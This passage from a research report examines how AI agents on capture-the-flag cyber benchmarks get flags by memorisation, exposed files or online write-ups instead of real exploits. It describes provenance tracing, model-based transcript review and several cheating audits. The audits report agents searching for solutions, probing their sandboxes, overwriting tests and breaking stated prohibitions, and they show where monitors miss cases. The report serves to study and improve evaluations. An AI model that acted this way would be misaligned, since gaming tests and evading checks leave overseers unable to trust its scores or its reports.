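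They entered five contests in 2025 and compared the results with the 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from their web-search experiment. The same three models each ran with two agent systems, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and had three attempts per task. On average, they solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. The gap appeared for every model:

| Model | Five live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
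| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 11.4% |

The three models also ranked in the same order on both sets, so if memorisation inflated the old scores, it did not change that order.

To check whether the live tasks were harder, Lee and colleagues compared the contests' CTFtime weights, which reflect participation, teams' results and community votes. The live contests had a mean weight of 39.64, compared with 31.64 for the NYU events. Lee and colleagues call the two sets broadly comparable, but the live contests were somewhat harder by this measure, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Each weight also covers a whole contest, so two contests with the same weight can contain very different tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate difficulty from contamination.

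The agents may also be better suited to the old tasks. Earlier researchers had evaluated both agent systems on existing benchmarks, and the agents' developers may have chosen prompts and tools that worked well there. An agent can be well adapted to a benchmark even if the benchmark was not in the underlying model's training data.

#### Telling the model not to remember

Lee and colleagues also tried to hold difficulty constant by running the same tasks with a different prompt, which told D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge and to rely only on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17 of 180, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 23 to 18. The two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 of 360, a relative drop of 29%.

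Lee and colleagues attribute a significant part of the original score to behaviour such as recalling known solutions, but their results support this only weakly. A simple test that treats the two sets of 360 results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in roughly one such experiment in ten. Because both prompts used the same tasks, a test that pairs the results by task would be more suitable, and could give a smaller or larger p-value.

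The instruction to rely on its own reasoning may also have led the agent to run fewer commands, give up sooner or avoid looking up legitimate documentation. Giving the same instruction during live contests would help separate these effects from the effect of memory, because there is no solution to remember. If the score fell there too, memory of the tasks could not explain that drop.

### Separating memory from difficulty

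The live comparison suggests that memorisation had an effect, while *AICrypto* and *CyberGym* found none. These results conflict less than they seem to. The live contests were probably harder than the old tasks, which would exaggerate any effect of memorisation. In *AICrypto*, the challenges with official solutions were probably harder than the rest, which would hide an effect. *CyberGym* had too few recent tasks to rule out a moderate effect, and its tasks had no flag to memorise.

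In the closed-book probe, Benkraouda and colleagues got no exact NYU CTF Bench flags from models newer than the three that Lee and colleagues tested. They probed only reverse-engineering tasks, but if the result holds for the other categories, recall of complete flags can't explain much of the 8-point gap in the live comparison. Remembered methods, easier tasks and agents adapted to the benchmark are more likely causes.

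The cleanest way to measure flag recall is to change only the flag. The evaluator runs the same model on the bakery task twice, once with the original flag and once with a new random flag in the same place. Both versions need the same exploit, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a lower score on the second. If the model submits the old flag on the second version, that is direct evidence of recall. The test doesn't measure whether the model remembers the method, which works with either flag.

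To measure remembered methods, an evaluator can compare two models with different cutoffs on the same two groups of tasks. Suppose an older model's training data ended in 2023 and a newer model's ended in 2025, and they get these invented scores:

| | Tasks from 2022 | Tasks from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 30% | 20% |
| Newer model | 40% | 38% |
| Gain | 10 points | 18 points |

Both models could have seen solutions to the 2022 tasks, but only the newer one could have seen solutions to the 2024 tasks. Its extra gain of 8 points on the 2024 tasks may therefore come from memory. Any difference in difficulty between the two groups cancels out if better skills would have raised the scores on both equally. That is a weaker assumption than equal difficulty, but it can still fail, for instance if the newer model improved most at the kind of task that was common in 2024.

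An evaluator could also test for memorisation by applying the same changes to old tasks and to tasks that no model has seen. The changes make both groups harder to read, but only the old tasks lose features that a model might recognise from training. A larger drop in score on the old tasks would suggest memorisation, provided that the original versions of both groups were about equally difficult.

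New tasks in the style of old ones can show whether recurring patterns in a benchmark inflate its scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from a benchmark and found that models still answered many questions correctly. To find out why, they produced 368 new items, some in the style of the old benchmark and some without its telltale wording. All eight models coped better with missing nouns on the items in the old style. They could not have seen these items before, so they were using clues in the wording rather than memory. A CTF benchmark could have similar patterns, such as always keeping the flag in the same place, and a model could benefit from them without remembering any of the tasks.

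These designs all estimate an average over many tasks. If memory caused the entire gap between NYU CTF Bench and the live contests, it would account for about 57% of the solves on the old tasks, but nobody could tell from the scores which solves those were. CoDeC likewise gives one score for a whole dataset.

Even a closed-book probe, which tests recall of a single flag, can't show how a model got that flag in a particular benchmark run. A model that recites the bakery flag could have submitted it from memory, but it may instead have edited the cookie and read the staff page. If the model fails to recite the flag, it may still have recalled it during the run with the help of a different prompt. To find out where the flag came from, the evaluator has to examine the run's trace.

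## Tracing a flag to its source in a single run

A trace often contains enough information to show where a flag came from, but someone has to look for it. CTF-ABACUS, a method Milner and colleagues published in August 2026, finds where the correct flag first appears in the run and where the agent first got past the target's defences. If the exploit came first, the agent probably earned the flag, but if the flag appeared before the exploit, the agent must have got it some other way.

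The same research group had already built a tool for judging traces, CTFJudge, which Shao and colleagues used on CTFTiny. It compares a summary of the agent's run with a summary of an expert's solution, grades the agent on six criteria, including its understanding of the vulnerability, its technical accuracy and its efficiency, and combines the grades into an index. The index can show differences between agents that don't appear in solve counts. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro had the higher average index. However, showing that an agent worked like an expert doesn't establish where its flag came from, and an agent that finds an exploit the expert didn't think of may get a poor grade for a real attack.

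### From trace to label

CTF-ABACUS starts by flattening the trace, or arranging everything in the run into one chronological list. The audited runs used the D-CIPHER agent system, which splits its record across several models. As *D-CIPHER* explains, each executor (a model that carries out one delegated job) starts with a fresh conversation, and the planning model receives only the executor's summary. Suppose an executor on the bakery task opens the staff page and reports that the flag is `demo{stale_but_valid}`. In the planner's conversation, the flag appears with no earlier source, just as it would if a model had recalled it. The flattened trace lists the staff page before the summary.

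A flattened trace should contain only what the models received. D-CIPHER cuts each command's output to 25,000 characters before a model reads it. If the flag appeared after that point, the model never saw it there, and a trace that stored the full output would wrongly show that output as the flag's source.

The next step is to label each of the agent's actions with a technique and a phase of a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses). The phases include vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting, and the techniques include writing a script to solve the task and submitting a flag. In the bakery run, sending the edited cookie would count as exploitation.

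The method then finds the first appearance of the correct flag and records its source, such as a command's output or the model's own words. Later appearances are weak evidence of the source, because they are often copies. The method ignores other strings in the flag's format. The planner may submit a wrong flag, learn that it was wrong and carry on. On Cybench, an agent may also test its attack on the local copy of a server and capture the dummy flag that Zhang and colleagues put there.

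The first genuine exploitation act must also be an attack that the agent carried out on the target itself, not one it only described in its plan or ran against a local copy. If there is no server, as with an encrypted file, the equivalent act would be running code that decrypts the file.

Provenance rules combine these findings. In outline, they work like this:

| Where the correct flag first appears | Working exploit before it? | Label |
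| --- | --- | --- |
| Output produced by the attack | Yes | Executed attack |
| The prompt, or a file the agent could read anyway | No | Direct exposure |
| A page or file from outside the task | No | External lookup |
| The model's own words | No | Undecided, so human reviewers examine the run |

Human reviewers take over when a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, because the model may have derived, recalled or guessed it. They check whether the reasoning leads from the task's material to the flag. A model that decodes the ROT13 puzzle letter by letter has derived the flag. If a model writes the bakery flag after seeing only the home page, it had no material to derive the flag from.

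### Three runs that end in the same flag

In all three invented runs below, the agent attempts the bakery task and submits `demo{stale_but_valid}`. In Run B, the task's builder left a copy of the staff page in the agent's container.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Opens the home page and sees the cookie `role=customer` | Opens the home page and sees the cookie `role=customer` | Opens the home page and sees the cookie `role=customer` |
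| Step 2 | Requests `/staff` and gets `403 Forbidden` | Requests `/staff` with `role=admin` and gets `403 Forbidden` | Writes that it knows this bakery from a student contest |
| Step 3 | Requests `/staff` with `role=staff` and gets a page with the flag | Searches its container for `demo{` and finds the flag in `old/staff.html` | Writes the flag |
| Step 4 | Submits the flag | Submits the flag | Submits the flag |
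| First appearance | The target's response | A file in the agent's container | The model's own words |
| Working exploit before it | Yes, the request in step 3 | No | No |
| Label | Executed attack | Direct exposure | Recall, after human review |

The flag check gives all three runs full marks, so their pass rate is 100%, but their verified solve rate is only 33%.

Run B shows why tracing a flag to an exploit requires checking that the exploit worked. The agent had the right idea about the cookie but chose the wrong value, so a reviewer skimming the trace would see an attack followed by a flag. Milner and colleagues found that 41.6% of unsupported recoveries came from runs that reached the exploitation phase.

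In Run C, the remark about the contest is suggestive, but the reviewer can rule out derivation without it, because nothing on the home page could have led the agent to the words in the flag. If the flag had been `demo{bread}`, the reviewer would also have had to consider a lucky guess.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues applied the method to six models' attempts at the 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny, the Hack The Box set and Cybench. The study covers 1,435 attempts, five fewer than one per model per task. Two judge models each assessed every attempt, producing 2,870 profiles.

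The agents recovered the correct flag in 1,056 attempts, a pass rate of 73.6%. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Origin of the flag | Recoveries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation confirmed by human reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| Neither of these ("unsupported") | 171 | 16.2% |

Direct exposure accounts for 151 of the unsupported recoveries, while recall and external lookup together account for 17. Reviewers classed 9 flags as recalled, which leaves 8 for lookup if no flag counts as both. About one in seven of all recovered flags came from exposure, and fewer than one in a hundred came from recall.

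The models may have memorised more than nine flags, because an agent that can solve a task, or read its flag in a file, doesn't need to recall it. The study counts only the flags that agents visibly took from memory, while the closed-book probe in the previous section tests what a model can recall when it has no other way to get the flag.

The share of recoveries that were unsupported ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, which also had the lowest pass rate of the four benchmarks. Difficulty may partly explain the difference, because the same number of exposed flags makes up a larger share of the successes on a hard benchmark. For example, if agents read five exposed flags and recover 45 others by solving the challenges, 10% of their recoveries are unsupported, but the share rises to 25% if they recover only 15 others.

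CTFTiny's low figure is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues tried to avoid trivial tasks, which should remove some where it is hard to tell whether a model solved the task or simply read the flag. But selecting tasks by difficulty would not reliably remove exposed flags, because a task with a readable flag would have looked easy. Milner, Shao and Rani worked on both CTFTiny and the audit, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

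#### The same task, earned by some models and not by others

Milner and colleagues also compared how different models got the flag on each task. At least one model recovered it on 196 tasks. If confirmed derivations count as supported, every recovery was supported on 61.7% of those tasks, no recovery was supported on 5.1%, and the remaining 33.2% had both supported and unsupported recoveries.

All six models got the flag through exposure on only five tasks. Those tasks can account for about 30 of the 151 exposure cases. The other 121 or so came from tasks where at least one model solved the task another way or failed to recover the flag. Deleting those five tasks would therefore leave most of the exposure cases in place. One agent solving a task properly also doesn't show that the task is clean.

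### Three real tasks

Cybench's `robust_cbc` is one of the tasks on which all six models read an exposed flag. It appears to be the Robust CBC challenge from SekaiCTF 2022, and CTFtime (2022) has a player's solution to it. The intended attack is on CBC-MAC, which produces a tag showing that a message came from someone with the secret key. CBC-MAC divides the message into blocks, combines each block with the previous result using the XOR operation, and encrypts the outcome. The final result is the tag.

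XOR has the useful property that applying the same value twice cancels it out. Suppose an attacker knows the tags of two messages, M and N. The attacker takes M, then adds N with its first block XORed with M's tag. When the calculation reaches the end of M, its running result is M's tag, which cancels the copy in the next block. From there, the calculation proceeds as if it had just started on N, so the combined message has N's tag:

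tag(M ‖ (N₁ ⊕ tag(M)) ‖ N₂ ‖ …) = tag(N)

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, ⊕ is XOR, and N₁, N₂ and so on are the blocks of N. The attacker now has a valid tag for a message that nobody with the key has approved. In the contest task, the player first had to send one message both with and without its padding (filler that completes the last block) to recover most of the value they needed to cancel.

None of the six models had to do any of this. The traces show only that the agents could find a readable string, although six successes on `robust_cbc` would otherwise look like good evidence of skill in cryptography. Zhang and colleagues' evaluator gives credit when the flag appears in a command's output, on the assumption that the flag appears only after an agent completes the task. That assumption is false for `robust_cbc`. Zhang and colleagues also supply each task with a solution script and run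 it automatically to check that the task is solvable. This confirms that the intended route works, but it doesn't test for other routes to the flag.

On `rev-76`, a reverse-engineering task, all six models also recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack, but reviewers confirmed that every model had derived it. For example, an invented task might supply source code that reverses the user's input and compares it with `dilav_tub_elats`. A model can read the code, reverse the string in its reasoning and submit `demo{stale_but_valid}` without running the program. An evaluator who accepted only executed attacks would give both `rev-76` and `robust_cbc` a score of zero, although the models showed the relevant skill on `rev-76`.

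The Cybench web task `back_to_the_past` gives a clear example of lookup. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reach the target, but the target's address repeatedly failed to resolve, and the agent found no service on the local network. D-CIPHER's container has internet access so that agents can install software. The agent used this access to go to the contest organisers' public GitHub repository, where a write-up contained the solution and the flag.

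According to the write-up, the site accidentally publishes its `.git` directory, which holds the project's version history. To solve the challenge, a player downloads the directory, finds the right earlier version and reads the flag there. The agent learned this procedure but never carried it out on the target. If it had, it would have earned the flag. If the same Git history had been in the agent's own container, that would have been a packaging mistake, and reading the flag there would have been direct exposure. A label based only on the kind of file would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

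As in the `msc_7` case, the agent could not reach what it needed to solve the task, so the run is unusually easy to classify.

### Scores and rankings

Milner and colleagues rescored the models, counting only executed attacks, and every model's score fell. They report drops of between 17.4% and 22.6%, but these must be percentage points. Across all attempts, the pass rate was 73.6% and executed attacks made up 53.7%. The difference of 19.9 points is within the reported range, while the relative drop of 27% is outside it.

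This rescoring counts confirmed derivations as failures, which is too strict for most purposes. Counting them as legitimate gives a verified solve rate of 61.7%, a drop of 11.9 points. This smaller drop is probably the better measure of how much the pass rate overstates the models' skill, although even a confirmed derivation is not evidence that the agent can carry out an attack.

The stricter scores also rank the models differently. On a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the rank correlation between the original and stricter scores was 0.60 across all tasks, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box set.

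The largest and smallest cuts differ by 5.2 points, so only models that started within 5.2 points of each other could have swapped places overall. On the 50-task Hack The Box set, each task is worth 2 points, so relabelling a few runs could reorder several of the six models there.

The size of the cut depended more on the benchmark than on the model. Milner and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between runs associated with a given factor. The model accounted for 0.22% of the variation, less than the 0.36% expected by chance, while the benchmark accounted for 3.69%, about 17 times its chance level. More than 95% of the variation remains unexplained, presumably because so much depends on the particular task and run. An evaluator who subtracts a fixed amount from every score would get the average roughly right but couldn't tell which successes to discount.

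The average cut was smallest on CTFTiny, at 11.4 points, and largest on InterCode-CTF, at 29.8. Cybench had a larger unsupported share than InterCode-CTF but lost fewer points, because the unsupported share is a percentage of recovered flags, while the cut is a percentage of all attempts and includes derivations. The agents recovered relatively few flags on Cybench, so they had fewer points to lose.

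### Why simpler detectors fail

Examining every trace in this detail takes time and money, so Milner and colleagues also tried cheaper tests. One applied a keyword rule to the command that revealed the flag. Such a rule might infer a shortcut from `cat`, which prints a file, or `grep`, which searches for text.

The keyword rule reached an F1 score of only 0.28. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of runs marked as shortcuts that really are shortcuts. Recall, which here has nothing to do with a model's memory, is the share of the real shortcuts that the rule finds. The formula is

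F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 runs are shortcuts and a rule marks 80 runs, 25 of them correctly. Its precision is 31% (25/80), its recall is 25% (25/100), and its F1 is 0.28. A program that marked all 1,056 recovered flags as unsupported would also have an F1 of 0.28, with a precision of 16.2% and a recall of 100%.

Keyword searches work poorly because honest solutions and runs where the flag was exposed often end with the same command. When a model recalls or derives the flag, there may be no command that shows where it came from.

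Milner and colleagues also looked for features of a whole run that might separate unsupported recoveries from executed attacks. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the probability that the feature picks out the unsupported run from a random pair with one run of each kind, counting ties as half.

For example, agents wrote a script to solve the task in 35.7% of executed attacks and 12.2% of unsupported recoveries. If the lack of a script counts as a warning sign, the possible pairs are:

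| Who wrote a script? | Share of random pairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent with the executed attack | 31% | Correct |
| Only the agent with the unsupported recovery | 8% | Wrong |
| Both or neither | 61% | Tie |

The AUC is 0.31 plus half of 0.61, or about 0.62, almost the same as the study's best result. An AUC this low is of little use for judging individual runs. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes AUCs between 0.55 and 0.60 as near chance, though for a different detection problem.

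Some features are more informative when they appear, such as steps labelled as reporting, which occur in 24.8% of unsupported recoveries but only 1.8% of executed attacks. The difference pointed the same way in 16 of the 20 within-task comparisons that were not ties. A reporting step is a good reason to look at a run more closely, but about three-quarters of unsupported recoveries don't contain one.

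Reaching the exploitation phase separates the groups better, since 88.7% of executed attacks reached it, compared with 41.6% of unsupported recoveries. But this feature can't replace the full method, because a judge who decides that a step was an exploit has already largely decided where the flag came from.

### How far to trust the labels

Milner and colleagues checked the method against human judgement on a sample of 92 and report agreement rates of 93.5% and 86.7%. If these rates held for all 1,056 recovered flags, humans would disagree with about 70 to 140 labels. That is a lot compared with the 171 unsupported recoveries, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

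High agreement is also easier to reach when most cases have the same answer. By the study's totals, a judge who approved every recovered flag would be right 83.8% of the time. If the sample had the same mix, and the question was whether each flag was legitimate, 86.7% agreement would be only slightly better than approving everything. That figure would be more impressive if the sample contained a larger share of difficult cases.

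A more basic limit is that human reviewers read the same traces as the judge models. If the model recalled the flag from memory but the trace doesn't show it, both will reach the same wrong answer, which raises the agreement rate. Several kinds of error can therefore survive this check, and they do not all shift the counts in the same direction.

Trivial tasks can make the exposure count too high. As with the `strings` example earlier, a judge may mistake the intended solution for a shortcut and label a legitimate solution as unsupported. This error is most likely on InterCode-CTF, because in some of its beginner tasks from picoCTF, players must find a password stored in plain text in the supplied source code.

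An exploit that didn't produce the flag could make the exposure count too low. Suppose the agent in Run B had set the correct cookie and opened a staff page that contained no flag, then found the flag in its own container. A rule that checks only the order of events would count the run as an executed attack, because a working exploit came before the flag. To avoid this, a judge has to check that the exploit produced the output in which the flag appears.

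When an agent follows a method it remembers from a write-up, CTF-ABACUS correctly records a working exploit, but it has no category for exploits that use a remembered method. The count of executed attacks is therefore too high as a measure of discovery, and recall influences the scores beyond the nine recalled flags.

Yu and colleagues studied a similar problem and found it hard to solve from a model's output, because a model given a document from its training data may write the same text whether it uses the document or its memory. They compared nine open models' internal states with and without the document. The change looked different for documents from the training data than for unfamiliar ones, and a detector based on this difference reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.95. The detector identifies whether a document was in the training data, but Yu and colleagues say it can't certify which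 source a model used on a particular occasion. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models.

A later exploit can also hide the fact that a model recalled a flag. Suppose a model knows the bakery flag but doesn't write it down, then edits the cookie and reads the staff page. The flag first appears in the target's response, so the run is labelled "executed attack". That label accurately records what the agent did to the target, but the count of recalled flags is one too low. If the model instead writes the flag before editing the cookie, the flag first appears in the model's own words and the run goes to human reviewers. If they label it as recall and look no further, the count of executed attacks is one too low. Two agents can know the same flag and carry out the same exploit, yet get different labels because only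 one of them wrote the flag before the exploit.

Human reviewers may also mistake recall for derivation, as could happen with the ROT13 puzzle. Each such mistake counts a recalled flag among the 115 derivations. Most of the errors involving memory undercount recalled flags, so nine is better read as a minimum. The figure of 151 for exposure could be too high or too low.

Milner and colleagues suggest that recording tool access and the sources of retrieved material would improve future audits. A log of every file and web page an agent opened would make it easier to trace a flag to a leftover file or a published write-up. It would help much less with memorised flags, because a model can recall a flag without opening anything.

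## Reviewing transcripts at scale, and why reported rates differ

Reading every run as closely as in the previous section takes too long for large evaluations. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) covers 6,390 runs, many with transcripts (traces) of more than 10,000 words. If every trace had 10,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, more than two working years. Evaluators therefore use language models to search traces for cheating. Published audits of hacking tasks report rates from 0.3% to 37.1%, partly because they count different things.

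### How a model reviews a trace

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes its system, which gives a reviewer model the full trace, a rubric and some background on the task. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new. The background includes whether the run passed and how the task's author meant it to be solved. For each kind of cheating it detects, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.

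CAISI averages the confidence scores of three reviewer models and reports detections that average at least 5. In Run B of the bakery task, where the agent found a forgotten copy of the staff page in its own container, a good reviewer would flag the step in which the agent searched for `demo{`. If the three models gave that step confidences of 9, 7 and 2, the average would be 6 and the detection would count.

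CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at first, for example any internet search. People then checked the flagged runs and tightened the rubric. This order makes sense because people can dismiss false alarms when they check the flagged runs, but nobody looks at the runs that weren't flagged.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from AISI, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. It warns that reviewer models sometimes start solving the task instead of grading it, lose track of details in long traces, or report things that aren't in the trace. Asking for the relevant passage reduces these false reports. The paper also recommends having people check some of the unflagged runs, and validating the whole system again whenever the reviewer model changes. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*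 points evaluators to Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI and Meridian Labs developed for building such reviewers.

### How much reviewers miss

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each search 1,081 traces from software, research, customer-service and cyber benchmarks for signs that the agent had access to information that gave away the answer. People graded 333 of these traces, and the researchers used those grades to estimate the models' accuracy on the whole set.

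| Reviewer | Real cases it flagged (sensitivity) | Clean runs it cleared (specificity) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Either of the two | 75% | 80% | 37% |

The graders could see the reviewers' verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement, so these figures could be too favourable. However, Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximise their reviewers' performance.

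Hacking tasks caused particular trouble. The reviewers flagged almost every trace from CVE-Bench, probably because agents on that benchmark are supposed to look for information they aren't meant to have. Clear rules can reduce false alarms, as CAISI found when it rewrote its task prompts to state exactly what agents could and could not do.

False alarms far outnumber real cases when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 contain cheating and the reviewer is as accurate as GPT-5.4 in the table. It flags 7 of the 10, along with about 158 of the 990 clean runs. People who check all 165 flags can remove the false alarms, but they never see the 3 runs the reviewer missed. The reported rate is then 0.7% when the true rate is 1%, so rates checked this way are usually lower bounds.

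Ruling out a low rate of cheating also requires a large sample. If a share r of runs contains cheating and the reviewer catches a share s of those cases, the chance of catching none in n runs is (1 − r × s)ⁿ. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if the reviewer catches half of all cases, ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 120 runs with no detected violations. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 2,000 runs.

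### Four audits of hacking tasks

CAISI published the earliest of the audits in November 2025. It searched logs it had collected for other purposes, from 14 models attempting the 40 Cybench tasks. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 0.3% of these logs, the model solved the task by cheating. That corresponds to the four runs, described earlier, in which GPT-5 or o3 used a solution from the internet. The figure appears to leave out the runs in which agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

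Since four runs were 0.3% of the total, there were between about 1,140 and 1,600 logs, or roughly 80 to 115 per model on average. At that sample size, finding no cheating by a particular model doesn't rule out a rate of a few per cent. CAISI also saw many more unsuccessful attempts to cheat than successful ones.

In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues published Meerkat, an audit of several benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench traces and implicated four models. The agents had overwritten tests or searched for public write-ups.

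AISI's July 2026 audit used the institute's own cyber tasks and counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. AISI had a language model label the actions in each run, revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how much it missed. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The 475 runs are consistent with five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in AISI's suite. The GPT models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet, while the Claude models more often tried to get around their sandbox's restrictions.

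The largest figure comes from Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, a company that works on AI for security. They tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. When the prompt did not mention cheating, 78 of the 210 successful attempts contained signs of it.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
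| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Successes due to an online solution | All Cybench logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Successes involving cheating | Successful Cybench traces | 3.4% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat | All runs on its own tasks | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | All passes without an anti-cheating rule | 37.1% |

### Dreadnode's pipeline

Kouremetis and colleagues looked for two kinds of cheating. Web cheating means searching for or opening a published solution. Infrastructure cheating means looking for the flag or the evaluator's files in the agent's own sandbox. Every trace went through up to four stages:

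1. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole trace and labelled it as clean or as containing one or both kinds of cheating.
2. A program searched the trace for suspicious text, such as a contest's name in a web search or a command that opens `/flag`.
3. If the program found something that the judge had not flagged, the judge looked at that action again in context.
4. A human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements, checked the flagged actions and spot-checked verdicts of medium confidence.

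The third stage lets the judge accept a command such as `cat /flag` when the agent sends it to the target as part of an exploit, but the same command counts as cheating when the agent runs it in its own sandbox.

Kouremetis and colleagues added the program after noticing that the judge missed evidence in traces of more than 100 messages, and the average trace had about 111. The pipeline automatically accepted the verdict when the judge and the program both cleared a run, so cheating that both missed would probably have gone undetected. The researchers did not first test the judge's accuracy on a separate set of traces.

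### Does a flagged search explain the pass?

Under the judge's instructions, searching for a solution counts as cheating even if the search finds nothing. Suppose an agent on the bakery task searches for "bakery ctf writeup", gets no results, then solves the task by editing the cookie and reading the staff page. The pipeline would label this a cheated pass.

In other runs, the search determined the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past the filter on a web task, then found a write-up with the missing trick and used it to capture the flag. Both kinds of run would get the same label. HackDetect, the stricter auditing method in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, requires its judge to establish that the answer was exposed, that the agent used it and that this affected the score.

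Dreadnode's prompt experiment gives an indirect way to estimate how much the cheating mattered. The standard rule required agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and prohibited reading the flag from the task's infrastructure or searching for the solution. The severe version included a notice that the evaluation was monitored, a list of the prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure.

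| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with attempted cheating | 167 (33.0%) | 90 (18.6%) | 43 (8.5%) |
| All passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Clean passes | 132 | 174 | 174 |

The middle column excludes Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under that prompt without doing anything.

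Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap of 78 between 210 total passes and 132 clean ones to cheating. But under the severe rule, the same models had 42 more clean passes on the same tasks, which suggests that many agents that had searched for solutions could probably have passed without them. If the models can get about 174 passes honestly, cheating added about 36, less than half of the gap.

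The estimate is rough because the severe rule may also have made some agents too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 20 clean passes under the standard rule and 14 under the severe one. Results also vary between runs. Even when neither of two runs involved cheating, a task's result changed between prompts 18.9% of the time.

The same problem affects the claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which had 10 passes without a rule, of which only 2 were clean. With rules in place it had 9 and 7 clean passes, so its score on these tasks without cheating is probably closer to 8 than to 2.

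On some tasks, though, the models do seem to have needed the help. Three cryptography tasks were passed 20 times without a rule, always with signs of cheating. Under the severe rule, the 22 models passed those tasks only four times, and none of those passes was clean.

One of the three is `robust_cbc`. All six models in the CTF-ABACUS study read an exposed flag on this task, but only 3 of Dreadnode's 22 models passed it without a rule, and none did under the severe rule. Dreadnode ran the challenge server in a separate sandbox from the agent, so its version probably lacked the readable copy of the flag. Two audits of the same benchmark can therefore differ because evaluators packaged the tasks differently.

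The rules also changed how agents cheated. With the severe rule instead of no rule, web cheating fell from 161 runs to 25, but infrastructure cheating rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Seven models probed their sandbox under the severe rule but never did so without a rule. In seven cases under the severe rule, a model mentioned the prohibition and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, wrote that it should not read it, and opened it about 80 messages later after failing to solve the task itself.

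### Putting the rates on the same scale

CAISI divided by all logs, while Meerkat divided only by successful ones, which gives a higher rate for the same number of cases. If the models in CAISI's logs had passed a fifth of their runs, the four cases would be about 1.5% of passes, much closer to Meerkat's 3.4%, though CAISI's actual pass rate may have been different.

Changing the denominator explains much less of Dreadnode's result. Dividing its 78 flagged passes by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Even the 36 passes that cheating may have added would be 7.1% of runs.

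The gap between Dreadnode's and CAISI's rates is more likely to come from the agents' tools than from rules against cheating. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through their shell and Python, whereas Dreadnode's had dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages. Lee and colleagues also saw frequent copying once they gave their agents a search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' rules against cheating may have lowered the earlier rates, but this can't explain the gap with CAISI, whose old Cybench prompts also had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

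Dreadnode also tested newer models and chose medium-difficulty tasks, where agents are more likely to get stuck and look for help. CAISI used all 40 tasks, including easy ones that give an agent little reason to search. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

AISI's rates are best compared with Dreadnode's attempt rates, and three models appear in both audits.

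| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

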